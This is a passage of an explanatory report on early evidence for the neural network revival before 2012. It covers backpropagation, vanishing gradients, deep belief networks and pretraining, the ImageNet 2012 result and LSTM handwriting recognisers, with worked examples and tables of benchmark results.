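# Early signs of the neural network revival before 2012

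## Where did neural networks stand in 2005, and what happened in 2012?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by adjusting to examples, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Neural networks are one family of such programs. They caused great excitement in the 1980s and then lost most of their following. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recall that in the late 1990s machine learning researchers had "largely forsaken" neural networks, and people working on images and speech ignored them. All three had stayed with neural networks throughout, so they are partly recalling a time when their own approach was out of favor, but the methods that other groups were still using in 2010 and 2011 support their account.

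In October 2012 a neural network won the best-known image recognition contest by about ten percentage points. Two years later almost every team in that contest used one. Between 2006 and the end of 2011 a handful of groups had published results that hinted at this shift, and it is an open question how much anyone could reasonably have concluded from them at the time.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and outputs a score for each possible answer. One or more hidden layers of units sit between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Training changes only the weights. A deep network has several hidden layers.

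The smallest possible case has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and each unit passes on any positive sum unchanged. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 0.8. The hidden unit then has the value 0.5, and the output is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the right answer was 1, the output is 0.6 too low.

Backpropagation works out how each weight contributed to that error, starting at the output and moving back. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by 0.5 times as much, because the hidden unit's value is 0.5. A small increase in the first weight raises it by 0.8 times as much, because its effect is multiplied by the second weight, which is 0.8. Multiplying both by the shortfall of 0.6 gives 0.30 and 0.48. These two numbers are (up to a sign) the gradient, the list of directions in which to move the weights. If we add a tenth of each, the second weight becomes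 0.83 and the first 0.548, and the output rises from 0.40 to about 0.45. A real training run repeats this over many thousands of examples, with up to millions of weights.

A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, a failure called overfitting. Researchers therefore hold some examples back as a test set. The test error is the share of these that the trained network gets wrong, and nearly every result in this history is a test error.

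### Why depth looked hopeless

In the example, the first weight affected the output through the second weight. In a network with ten layers, it does so through nine others. Each layer on the way back multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of the non-linear function, and the usual functions of the time were S-shaped curves that are nearly flat at both ends. The logistic function, a common choice, has a maximum slope of 0.25. With weights of 1 and that maximum slope, the signal shrinks to 0.25 of its original size after one layer, about 0.06 after two and about 0.001 after five. The layers nearest the input then hardly learn, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem.

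Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, calculated the shrinkage for the random starting weights that people commonly used. The variance of the signal falls to a third at each layer, even if the slopes are all 1. Its typical size therefore falls to about 0.58 of its previous value at each layer, or to a sixteenth over five layers. But they also found that this pattern reversed soon after training began, so repeated multiplication cannot be the whole explanation. A second cause was saturation. In networks of logistic units, training quickly pushed the top hidden layer onto the flat part of the curve, where almost no signal gets through. Their network with four hidden layers eventually came out of saturation, but the one with five never did.

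The other worry was that training would stop at a poor solution. Training is like walking downhill on a landscape whose height is the network's error, and the walk may end in a hollow well above the lowest point. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2006), in slides for that year's NIPS conference, one of the main meetings in machine learning, said the field had neglected deep networks because training got stuck in "mediocre solutions". They traced this observation back to 1992.

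Bengio (2009), in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, reported that networks with one or two hidden layers had generally worked and that deeper ones had consistently done worse. This seems odd, since a deeper network can represent nearly anything a shallower one can. Part of the evidence, as Bengio acknowledged, consisted of unpublished failures. LeCun and colleagues later rejected the explanation that training got stuck in poor local minima, writing in 2015 that these are rarely a problem in large networks. Still, deep networks usually did train poorly when people tried them in 2005.

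The convolutional network (CNN) was the one standing exception. It applies the same small learned filters across a whole image, so a 5-by-5-pixel filter needs only 25 weights for a greyscale image of any size. Further layers pool neighbouring responses, which makes the result less sensitive to small shifts, and then look for patterns in the pooled responses. CNNs with several layers could be trained, though Bengio said in 2009 that nobody had really clarified why. By the late 1990s, according to LeCun and colleagues, a system built on a CNN was reading more than 10% of all cheques in the United States. Banks were therefore using a fairly deep network while most of the field regarded such networks as a dead end.

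### What people used instead

For images, the standard approach had two stages. First, an expert chose what to measure, such as the direction of edges in each small patch of the picture. These measurements are called hand-designed features. Then a classifier learned to distinguish the classes using only these features. The usual classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. SVMs were attractive partly because training one is a problem with a single best answer, which the algorithm reliably finds without getting stuck on a worse one. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) described a general drift towards ever more complex SVMs, even for handwritten digits, where neural networks had a long record.

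Speech researchers relied on the hidden Markov model (HMM), a probabilistic model of sequences. It treats an utterance as a series of hidden states, each standing for a piece of a speech sound, with probabilities for moving from one state to the next. A second set of probabilities measures how well each state fits the sound at a given moment. The standard tool for these was the Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell curves. According to Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, neural networks were popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s but could not clearly beat the combination of HMMs and Gaussian mixtures.

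Two benchmarks come up often in the years that follow. One is MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A difference of 0.1 percentage points in test error therefore amounts to ten test images.

TIMIT is a small collection of recordings of Americans reading sentences aloud. A system's score is the share of individual speech sounds it gets wrong. TIMIT was convenient for trying out ideas, but the task was still fairly far from transcribing ordinary speech with a large vocabulary.

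### The result of October 2012

ImageNet is a collection of some 15 million photographs, labelled in roughly 22,000 categories by people recruited online. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest using a subset of it, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Entrants could give five guesses for each test image, and the top-five error is the share of images for which all five were wrong.

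The organisers released the full results of the 2012 contest on 13 October, according to the timeline in KubeDojo's *The ImageNet Smash*. The table gives each team's best score from the official results list in ImageNet (2012), plus the winner's score without extra data.

| Team | Method | Top-five error |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVision (Toronto), extra ImageNet data | CNNs | 15.3% |
| SuperVision, supplied data only | CNNs | 16.4% |
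| ISI (Tokyo) | Hand-designed features, linear classifiers | 26.2% |
| Oxford | Hand-designed features, SVMs | 27.0% |
| XRCE/INRIA | Hand-designed features, linear SVMs | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | Hand-designed features, SVMs | 29.6% |
| LEAR-XRCE | Hand-designed features, nearest class average | 34.5% |

People usually compare SuperVision's 15.3% error with the runner-up's 26.2%. Both figures are right, but the comparison slightly overstates SuperVision's lead because the 15.3% entry had also learned from additional labelled images. On the supplied data alone, the gap was 9.8 points. Both SuperVision entries averaged the outputs of several separately trained networks. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported an error of 18.2% for a single network, which would still have won by eight points. The three best rivals were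 within one point of each other and used hand-designed features, as had the winners of 2010 (28.2%) and 2011 (25.8%). A later analysis by ImageNet (2013) found SuperVision ahead of the runner-up in nearly all categories.

The network had five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones. It had 60 million weights, about fifty for every training image, so overfitting was an obvious danger. Krizhevsky and colleagues reduced it in two main ways. They trained on random crops and mirror images of the photographs, which multiplied the number of (highly similar) examples by 2,048. They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in certain layers with probability one half every time the network processes a training example, so that no unit can rely on particular others. They reported that the network overfitted substantially if either method was left out.

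To speed up training, they replaced the S-shaped curve with the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for a negative sum and the sum itself for a positive one. Its slope for positive sums is exactly 1, so it does not shrink the signal on the way back. In a test on a smaller set of images, a network of these units reached a given training error six times faster than one with the older curve. Training the full network took five to six days on two graphics cards (GPUs), processors built for video games that are also very good at the arithmetic of neural networks. Depth also mattered, since removing any one of the middle layers lowered the accuracy of the network's first guess by about two percentage points.

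Of the main ingredients in the 2012 result, only dropout was new that year. Backpropagation and CNNs dated from the 1980s, ImageNet from 2009, and the use of rectified linear units in this line of work from 2010. Other groups had already trained CNNs on graphics cards. Krizhevsky and colleagues did not use pretraining, the layer-by-layer preparation on unlabelled data that had renewed discussion of deep networks in 2006, though they expected it would help. Their network started from small random weights, an approach that was thought not to work. In a 2017 reprint, they attributed the earlier failures to too little labelled data and far too little computation.

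The field quickly adopted deep CNNs. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' own history, the vast majority of entries used them in 2013, and almost all teams did in 2014. The winning error rate fell from 11.7% in 2013 to 6.7% in 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that it then fell to 3.57% in 2015, below a trained human's roughly 5%, and to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest.

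Dotan and Milli (2019) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that ImageNet changed how researchers evaluated methods as well as which methods they used, because they came to judge methods mainly where data and computing power are plentiful, which is where deep networks do best. SVMs and other older methods can often do better on small data sets. This description seems right to me, and the shift made forecasting harder, because someone forecasting in 2009 had to guess which tests the field would care about as well as which methods would do best on them.

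### What counts as an early signal, and for whom

In this report, an early signal is a result that was public by the end of 2011 and should have made a reasonable observer think it more likely that neural networks would become the leading method in machine learning. This cut-off is more than nine months before the ImageNet result and excludes dropout.

Under this definition, a result can be an early signal even if a neural network takeover remains unlikely. Suppose an observer puts the chance of a takeover at 5%, then sees a result that is three times as likely if the takeover is coming as it would be otherwise. The observer's estimate should rise to only about 14%, but the result is still an early signal. A benchmark record hardly counts, however impressive it looked, if some neural network would have set it whether or not a takeover was coming.

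How much a result meant also depended on who was looking, so it helps to imagine three people at the end of 2005. The first is a neural network specialist who knows about the cheque readers, hears about results before they appear in print and has probably watched a few deep networks fail to train. The second works in another subfield of machine learning, say SVMs, and can follow any paper but reads only a few on neural networks. This researcher will want to know whether the SVM in the comparison was a good one. The third is a well-read outsider, perhaps an engineer or an investor, who follows the science press and can understand that a system won a contest but cannot independently judge whether the contest matters.

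## What did the deep belief networks of 2006 show?

*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, restarted the discussion of deep networks. Hinton, Osindero and Teh trained a network with three hidden layers to recognise the MNIST digits, and it made slightly fewer errors than a good SVM. Sending an error signal back through many layers was difficult, so they first set the weights one layer at a time (pretraining), using the labels only at the top, and then adjusted all the layers together (fine-tuning).

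Specialists could have known about this a little earlier, because Hinton (2005) had already described a digit model with three hidden layers and 1.7 million connections. The journal received the full paper in June 2005.

### The restricted Boltzmann machine

A deep belief network is built from restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), which are networks with two layers. The visible units hold the data, such as pixels, and the hidden units act as feature detectors. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but the machine is called "restricted" because units in the same layer don't connect to each other. Each unit is set to on (1) or off (0) at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights.

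An RBM gives every combination of states an energy:

E(v, h) = −Σ bᵢvᵢ − Σ cⱼhⱼ − Σ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

Here vᵢ and hⱼ are the states of visible unit i and hidden unit j, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. The biases bᵢ and cⱼ make each unit more or less likely to be on, regardless of the other units. The probability of a combination of states is proportional to e^(−E), so combinations with lower energy are more probable. A positive weight lowers the energy when both of its units are on.

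With no connections inside a layer, the hidden units are independent of each other once the visible states are known, and vice versa. This makes both conditional probabilities easy to calculate:

P(hⱼ = 1 | v) = σ(cⱼ + Σ vᵢwᵢⱼ)

P(vᵢ = 1 | h) = σ(bᵢ + Σ hⱼwᵢⱼ)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function.

Training should make the training images probable. The exact rule compares two averages for each weight: how often its two units are on together when the RBM is looking at data, and how often they are on together when it runs freely. Running freely means drawing the hidden states from the visible ones, then the visible from the hidden, and so on until the starting image no longer matters. That takes far too long to do for every update. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton had published in 2002, usually stops after a single round trip:

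Δwᵢⱼ = ε (⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction)

The angle brackets stand for averages over examples, and ε is a small step size.

In a simple example, an RBM has two pixels and one hidden unit. The first pixel's weight is 1, the second's is −0.5, and all biases are zero. The training image has both pixels on.

1. The hidden unit receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it switches on with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62. Suppose it does.
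2. The RBM now reconstructs the image from the hidden unit. The first pixel comes on with probability σ(1) = 0.73 and the second with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.38. Suppose only the first comes on.
3. Given this reconstruction, the hidden unit receives 1 and switches on with probability 0.73. Suppose it does so again.
4. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight changes by 0.1 × (1×1 − 1×1) = 0 and the second by 0.1 × (1×1 − 0×1) = 0.1.

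The second weight rises from −0.5 to −0.4. A simpler version of the rule, applied to each unit on its own, raises the second pixel's bias from 0 to 0.1. Both changes make the missing pixel more likely to appear next time. This RBM has only eight possible states, and summing over them shows that the update raised the probability of the training image from 26.6% to 29.2%. Other random draws could have moved the weights the wrong way, which is why real training averages over many images. Nobody could compute the same sum for the bottom RBM in the digit network, which had 784 pixels and 500 hidden units, giving it 2^1284 possible states.

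### Stacking the layers

A deep belief network (DBN) generates images from the top down. The top layers settle on a pattern, and each layer below turns it into something more detailed, ending with pixels. Training such a model requires working out which hidden causes probably produced a given image, which earlier attempts had failed to do.

Hinton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a house that jumps. An earthquake or a truck hitting the house could be responsible, and the odds against each are about 22,000 to one. The two causes are independent until someone sees the house jump. They then become strongly linked, because learning about an earthquake removes the reason to suspect a truck, an effect called explaining away. In a layer of 500 hidden units, every unit can explain away many others, which makes it infeasible to calculate their probabilities exactly.

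An RBM does not have this problem, because its hidden units are independent given the pixels. Hinton and colleagues showed that an RBM is equivalent to a belief network with infinitely many layers that all share the same weights, in which the upper layers exactly cancel the explaining away. Their training procedure follows from this equivalence. They first trained an RBM on the images and froze its weights. They then passed every training image through it, trained another RBM on the resulting hidden activities, froze that one, and continued upwards. Each new RBM replaced the imaginary infinite stack above the frozen layer with a better model. The procedure is called "greedy" because each layer was trained as well as possible without regard to later layers.

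There was also a mathematical argument that adding layers should help. For any image v and any guess Q(h|v) about its hidden causes,

log p(v) ≥ Σ Q(h|v) [log p(h) + log p(v|h)] − Σ Q(h|v) log Q(h|v)

The sums run over all patterns h of the first hidden layer. The two sides are equal only if Q is exactly right, which it is at the moment of freezing, when all the layers still share their weights. After that, the new RBM changes only p(h), the probability that the model gives to each pattern h. Fitting those patterns better raises the right-hand side, so log p(v), averaged over the training data, cannot end up lower than it was at the freeze. For the third and later layers, only the bound is guaranteed not to fall, and log p(v) itself might.

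The guarantee requires exact maximum-likelihood training of each RBM, so it does not hold under contrastive divergence, as Hinton and colleagues pointed out. The proof also assumes layers of equal size, so that each new RBM can start from the weights of the one below. The digit network met neither condition. Even if it had met both, the guarantee would have concerned only the probability of the training images, and people cared about whether the network could tell a 4 from a 9. The guarantee was a good reason to try the method, but the evidence that it worked had to come from experiments.

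### The digit result

The network had layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 hidden units above the 784 pixels, with ten label units attached to the top layer, and about 1.7 million weights in total. Pretraining took 30 sweeps through the training images per layer, or a few hours per layer on an ordinary processor of the time. The test error after pretraining was 2.49%.

Fine-tuning took much longer, about a week. Hinton and colleagues used an "up-down" procedure instead of backpropagation. On the way up, the network infers hidden states from a real image and adjusts the weights that generate images. On the way down, it generates an image from the top layers and adjusts the weights that infer hidden states. After 300 sweeps and another 59 on the full training set, the test error was 1.25%. To classify a digit, the network tries each of the ten labels and picks the most probable. It can also generate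 digits. If the label is fixed at "3" and the top layers are left to settle, the network produces a picture of a 3.

The comparisons below are the ones that Hinton and colleagues gave in 2006.

| Method | Knows pixel layout? | Extra distorted images? | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBN, three hidden layers | No | No | 1.25% |
| SVM | No | No | 1.4% |
| Backpropagation, two hidden layers | No | No | 1.51% |
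| Backpropagation, one hidden layer | No | No | 1.53% |
| Backpropagation, older recipe, two hidden layers | No | No | 2.95% |
| CNN | Yes | No | 0.95% |
| CNN | Yes | Yes | 0.4% |

The DBN had the best result only on the version of the task in which the program gets no information about the layout of the image. Scrambling the pixels of every digit in the same way would not change its score. This is a fair way to compare general learning methods, but there is little reason to ignore the layout when the goal is to read handwriting. A CNN from the 1990s, which did use the layout, scored better without any extra data. At NIPS that December, slides by Bengio and colleagues described the DBN as beating the state of the art on "knowledge-free MNIST". This was accurate, but an outsider could easily have missed the importance of "knowledge-free".

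### How much does a gap of 15 digits prove?

The deep belief network's 1.25% error rate is 125 errors on 10,000 test images, compared with about 140 for the SVM and about 150 for the best general-purpose backpropagation networks. With a different sample of test digits, a count of 125 would typically vary by about 11. If the DBN and the SVM made their errors independently, the difference in their counts would typically vary by about 16, more than the observed gap of 15.

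Treating the two methods' error counts as independent is too pessimistic, because both were tested on the same images and both will tend to misread an illegible digit. Only the digits that exactly one method got wrong help to compare them. Counted this way, the DBN's lead over the SVM is significant at the usual 5% level if the two shared at least 104 of the DBN's 125 errors, which would be a lot of overlap for such different methods. The lead over backpropagation needs only about 50 shared errors, which is quite plausible. The test results are therefore decent evidence that the DBN beat the backpropagation networks and weak evidence that it beat the SVM.

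Further training was another source of noise. Hinton and colleagues trained their final network for another six weeks to see whether it would improve, and the test error varied between 1.12% and 1.31%. That range, equal to 19 test digits, is wider than the network's lead over the SVM.

The backpropagation results also gave reason to wonder how much further better technique could take ordinary networks. One recipe for an ordinary network produced an error rate of 2.95%, while more careful ones, with a better error function, small starting weights and gentle learning, produced 1.53% or less. That improvement was far larger than the 0.26 points that separated plain backpropagation from the DBN. In 2010, plain backpropagation did reach a much lower error rate.

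### Autoencoders, and a controlled comparison

In July 2006, the same Toronto group brought the idea to a much larger audience with a companion paper in *Science*, *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* (Hinton and Salakhutdinov, 2006). Hinton and Salakhutdinov trained autoencoders. An autoencoder passes its input through a narrow middle layer and is trained to reconstruct it, so the middle layer has to hold a compact summary. They pretrained a stack of RBMs, unfolded it into an encoder and a mirror-image decoder, and fine-tuned the result with ordinary backpropagation.

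One test used artificial pictures of curves. Three random points determined each curve, so six numbers were enough to describe a picture of 784 pixels. With pretraining, a network whose encoder had layers of 400, 200, 100, 50, 25 and 6 units learned to compress and rebuild the curves almost perfectly. When training started from random weights instead, the same network output the average picture for every input.

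The autoencoder results are weaker evidence for depth itself. A shallow autoencoder could learn the curves from random weights, though pretraining made it much faster. When both networks were pretrained and had about the same number of weights, the deep one did only slightly better than the shallow one, and its advantage disappeared as the networks grew.

Hinton and Salakhutdinov also compressed newswire stories, each represented by its counts of 2,000 common word stems, into ten numbers. These codes were better for finding related stories than those from latent semantic analysis, a standard method. For MNIST, they took a network of the same shape as the original DBN, pretrained it without labels, and fine-tuned it with backpropagation, which gave an error rate of 1.2%. Most people went on to use this simpler recipe of pretraining followed by backpropagation.

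Neither Toronto paper compared deep classifiers with and without pretraining under the same conditions. Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal soon made this comparison, and had a technical report out by 21 August. In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2006) trained five kinds of network on MNIST. The deep ones had three hidden layers, and the group chose the layer sizes for each kind by its performance on separate validation images. They then repeated the experiment with only 20 units in the top hidden layer.

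| Network | Test error | Test error, 20 top units | Training error, 20 top units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, pretrained as a DBN | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Deep, pretrained as autoencoders | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Deep, pretrained layer by layer on labels | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Deep, random start | 2.4% | 2.2% | 0.59% |
| One hidden layer, random start | 1.9% | 5.0% | 3.6% |

Pretraining halved the error of the deep network, from about 240 misclassified digits to about 120. That gap is large enough to be convincing without considering which errors the networks shared. Without pretraining, the deep network did worse than the shallow one, as many in the field would have expected. Pretraining with autoencoders also helped, so the benefit did not depend on RBMs or on the theory that had led to them. Any reasonable way of learning the structure of the images one layer at a time seemed to work.

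But the baselines were not the strongest available. The Montreal group's shallow network had an error rate of 1.9%, when others had reached 1.53% with a single hidden layer. Their deep network, when started from random weights, did much worse than a carefully tuned network with two hidden layers, which had reached 1.51%. Some of the halving probably occurred because the networks without pretraining were poorly initialized.

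Bengio and colleagues also found a case in which pretraining failed. They tried to predict next month's return on a cotton futures contract from 13 averages of past returns and squared returns. A standard DBN had a test error of 45.0%, slightly worse than the 43.0% of a deep network with no pretraining. Using visible units better suited to such data reduced the DBN's error to 35.8%, and also using the labels during pretraining reduced it to 31.4%. Pretraining learns whatever patterns dominate the input, and in financial data these may have little to do with future returns, even though in pictures of digits they have a lot to do with which digit is shown.

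### The MNIST record

At the same conference, Yann LeCun's group at New York University reported results from pretraining a CNN without RBMs. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues (2006) learned 50 small filters from unlabelled 5-by-5-pixel patches of the digits, requiring that each patch could be rebuilt from a few active filters. They then used these filters as the starting weights of the CNN's first layer and trained the network as usual.

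| Training images | Random start | Pretrained first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.01% | 0.89% |
| 60,000 | 0.70% | 0.60% |
| 60,000 plus 550,000 distorted copies | 0.49% | 0.39% |

The 0.39% error rate was the lowest anyone had reported on MNIST, but it beat the previous record of 0.40%, from 2003, by only one test digit. Ranzato and colleagues said the two results did not differ statistically, so the new record was not evidence of an improvement. The consistent gain from pretraining is more interesting. Pretrained networks classified ten to twelve more digits correctly at each size of training set, although all three comparisons used the same test images.

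The same results suggest that more data and a larger network already helped more than pretraining in 2006, at least for CNNs, though few people seem to have drawn much from this. Adding distorted copies lowered the error of the randomly started network from 0.70% to 0.49%, twice as much as pretraining the first layer did. A larger network had also helped, since LeCun's original CNN, with far fewer filters, had an error of 0.95%.

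### Why did pretraining help?

Bengio and colleagues had suggested that pretraining helps optimisation by starting a deep network near a good solution, so it is less likely to get stuck at a poor one. Their own results cast doubt on this explanation. A stuck network should do badly on its training data too, but all five kinds of network fitted the training images almost perfectly when the top layer was large.

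The researchers suspected that the top two layers of a randomly initialised network could memorise the digits by themselves, even if the lower layers passed up a jumbled signal. To make this harder, they ran the version with only 20 units in the top layer. Training error rose in the networks without any pretraining, to 0.59% for the deep one, but stayed at zero in the pretrained networks. This fitted the explanation that pretraining helps with optimisation.

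Four years later, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a larger Montreal study, *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010). They trained up to 400 copies of each network from different random starting weights. With two hidden layers, the average error on MNIST was 1.77% without pretraining and 1.37% with it. The standard deviation between copies was about 0.1 points in both cases, so lucky starting weights did not explain the improvement. With pretraining, the error fell steadily as the number of hidden layers rose from one to four, whereas without it the error rose after two layers and networks with five did not train successfully.

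Erhan and colleagues set the optimisation story against a rival, regularisation. A regulariser is anything that restricts a network so that it overfits less. If pretraining helps optimisation, pretrained networks should reach a lower training error. If it regularises, they should have a higher training error and still do better on the test images. Several experiments favoured regularisation:

- In networks with two or three hidden layers, pretraining did not reliably lower the training error, but at any given level of training error the pretrained networks did better on test data.
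- Pretraining made small networks worse. This is what one expects from a restriction on a network that already has too little capacity.
- When they repeated the test with 20 top units and let training run its full course, the pretrained networks ended with the higher training error. Bengio and colleagues had stopped training early, which may have produced their result.

They also ruled out the possibility that pretraining helps only by giving the weights a better overall size. They drew new random weights from the same distribution as the pretrained ones, which preserved the overall size of the weights but not their learned patterns. Two-layer networks started this way had an error of 1.69%, much closer to the 1.77% of an ordinary random start than to the 1.37% of pretraining.

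Erhan and colleagues trained networks on a stream of ten million distorted digits and found that the advantage of pretraining did not fade. The benefit of a regulariser should fade as data become plentiful, because there is less overfitting to prevent. A pretrained network even had a lower error on its own training examples, which suggests that pretraining helps optimisation. They proposed that the examples a network sees early in training push its weights into a region they never leave, and that pretraining leads them to a good region. To support this, they replaced one million examples at a time and found that changes near the beginning altered the final network more than changes in the middle did.

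A reader in 2010 who took this study at face value would have expected pretraining to remain useful however much labelled data there was. Erhan and colleagues cautioned that other data might lead to other conclusions, and the ten-million-digit experiment used a single random start for each kind of network. The more serious limitation turned out to be that the networks without pretraining got their starting weights from the usual method, which was bad.

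### What made pretraining unnecessary

The flaw in that recipe was the shrinking signal that Glorot and Bengio analysed in the same year, also in Montreal. Their remedy was a small change to the variance of the weights. Suppose a layer receives n inputs and sends its output to m units. On the way forward, the layer multiplies the variance of the signal by n times the variance of the weights. On the way back, it multiplies it by m times the variance of the weights. The signal stays steady in both directions only if both factors equal 1, which is possible only if n = m. As a compromise, they set the variance of the weights to 2/(n + m).

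For layers of 1,000 units, the usual method set each weight to a random value between −0.032 and 0.032. The new method differed only in using a range 1.7 times as wide, from −0.055 to 0.055.

They tested it on networks with five hidden layers, using the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve centred on zero. On artificial pictures of overlapping triangles, parallelograms and ellipses, the error fell from 27.15% to 15.60%. On MNIST it fell only from 1.76% to 1.64%, and on two sets of small photographs it fell by two or three percentage points. With the older logistic curve and the usual starting weights, the error on the overlapping shapes was 82.61%.

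Pretraining still gave better results on MNIST. Erhan and colleagues got an error rate of 1.37% with two pretrained layers, against 1.64% without pretraining, and Glorot and Bengio claimed only to have removed a good part of the difference. But networks with five hidden layers were now training from random weights, and one of them had an error rate of 50.47% on 100,000 of the artificial pictures, compared with 59.47% for an SVM. By 2010, pretraining was no longer essential for deep networks.

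The other part of the remedy was the rectified linear unit, which the ImageNet winners of 2012 also used. Nair and Hinton used these units in RBMs in 2010. In 2011 Glorot, Bordes and Bengio reported that deep networks built from them reached their best results without pretraining when labelled examples were plentiful. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton agreed in their 2015 review that pretraining was needed only for small data sets. Unsupervised pretraining later returned on a vast scale in language models, which learn to predict text before they learn to follow instructions, but backpropagation trains all their layers at once.

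The early sign in 2006 was that deep networks could be trained, and the comparison by Bengio and colleagues was better evidence for this than the 1.25% error rate that got the attention. The comparison removed one of the main reasons for ignoring deep networks, and it came from a second laboratory that had got the method to work in more than one form. An SVM researcher could fairly object that the results were limited to handwritten digits and toy pictures, and that SVMs were barely behind. That researcher had good reason to think a neural network takeover was somewhat more likely than before, but not yet enough reason to switch fields.

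The explanation for the result was less reliable than the result itself. Hinton and Salakhutdinov wrote in 2006 that it had been obvious since the 1980s that deep autoencoders would work well if computers were fast enough, data sets were large enough and the starting weights were close enough to a good solution. They said all three conditions were now met. Most of the excitement was about the starting weights. Within five years, better random starting weights and a different type of unit had largely solved that problem, while computers and data sets still had a long way to grow.

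## How did recurrent networks win handwriting competitions in 2009?

Most of the excitement after 2006 was about pretraining, but Alex Graves and Jürgen Schmidhuber were already training networks with five hidden layers by ordinary backpropagation from small random weights. Graves worked at the Technical University of Munich, and Schmidhuber worked both there and at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA. They used the networks to read handwriting, and in 2009 the networks won three competitions at the International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition (ICDAR), a leading conference on machine reading.

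Joined-up handwriting is harder to read than MNIST digits, which come one to an image, because the letters have to be separated as well as recognised, and each task is hard to do without the other. HMMs do both together, which is one reason handwriting researchers liked them. Their main weakness is that they assume the marks at each point depend only on the current hidden state, whereas human readers often rely on the neighbouring letters. *A Novel Connectionist System for Unconstrained Handwriting Recognition* (Graves, Liwicki and colleagues, 2009) shows a handwritten "defence" that is clear as a word, although its "n" is ambiguous on its own.

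A recurrent network can use this kind of context. It reads a sequence step by step, and its hidden units receive their own previous outputs along with each new input, so earlier inputs can affect later outputs. But backpropagation must pass through the time steps as well as the layers, and the signal shrinks or explodes, as it does in a very deep network. According to Graves and colleagues, ordinary recurrent networks struggle to link events more than about ten steps apart. If each step is one column of pixels from a page scanned at 300 dots per inch, ten steps cover less than a millimetre.

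### The LSTM cell

Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, replaces the ordinary hidden unit with a memory cell. The cell stores a number, called its state. Three gates control this state, each with a value between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). The input gate controls how much new information enters the state, the forget gate controls how much of the old state is kept, and the output gate controls how much of the state reaches the rest of the network.

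At step t, with input xₜ, the cell calculates:

Input gate: iₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + p₁sₜ₋₁)

Forget gate: fₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + p₂sₜ₋₁)

New information: gₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁)

State: sₜ = fₜsₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

Output gate: oₜ = σ(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + p₄sₜ)

Output: hₜ = oₜ tanh(sₜ)

Here σ is the logistic function again, hₜ₋₁ stands for the previous outputs of all the cells in the layer, and W, U and p are weights that the network learns. (The equations omit biases.)

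Suppose the state starts at 0, the input gate opens fully and the new information is 0.8. The state becomes 0.8. If the input gate then stays shut for 20 steps, new inputs can't overwrite the state. With the forget gate at 0.99 throughout, the state decays only to 0.8 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.65.

The same arithmetic protects the gradient. Along the direct path from one state to the next, which has no S-shaped curve and no weight other than the gate, a small change in sₜ₋₁ changes sₜ by fₜ times as much. With the gate at 0.99, an error signal keeps 82% of its size over 20 steps. In an ordinary recurrent unit with a logistic curve and a weight of 1, it keeps less than a trillionth over the same 20 steps.

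A forget gate of 0.5 would still reduce the signal to about a millionth over the same 20 steps, so LSTM does not rule out vanishing gradients, but it lets the network learn when to keep information and when to drop it. The 1997 version had no forget gate, so the factor was always exactly 1 and the cell had no good way to clear its contents. Felix Gers and colleagues added the gate in 2000.

### Scanning an image from four corners

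A basic LSTM reads in one direction. In a line of text, the letters on either side of a character help identify it, so a bidirectional network uses two LSTM layers, one reading forwards and the other backwards, and combines their outputs.

An image has a second dimension. One could feed it to the network a column at a time, but then moving the writing up by a single pixel would make every column look completely different. Graves and Schmidhuber, in *Offline Handwriting Recognition with Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2008), used a version of LSTM that moves across the image in both dimensions. A cell scanning from the top left receives the state of its left-hand neighbour and the state of the one above, and has a separate forget gate for each:

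s(x, y) = i·g + f₁·s(x−1, y) + f₂·s(x, y−1)

The gates also receive the outputs of both neighbours. At each point, this layer uses only the part of the image above and to the left, so the network has four such layers, each starting in a different corner. Together they use the whole image at every point.

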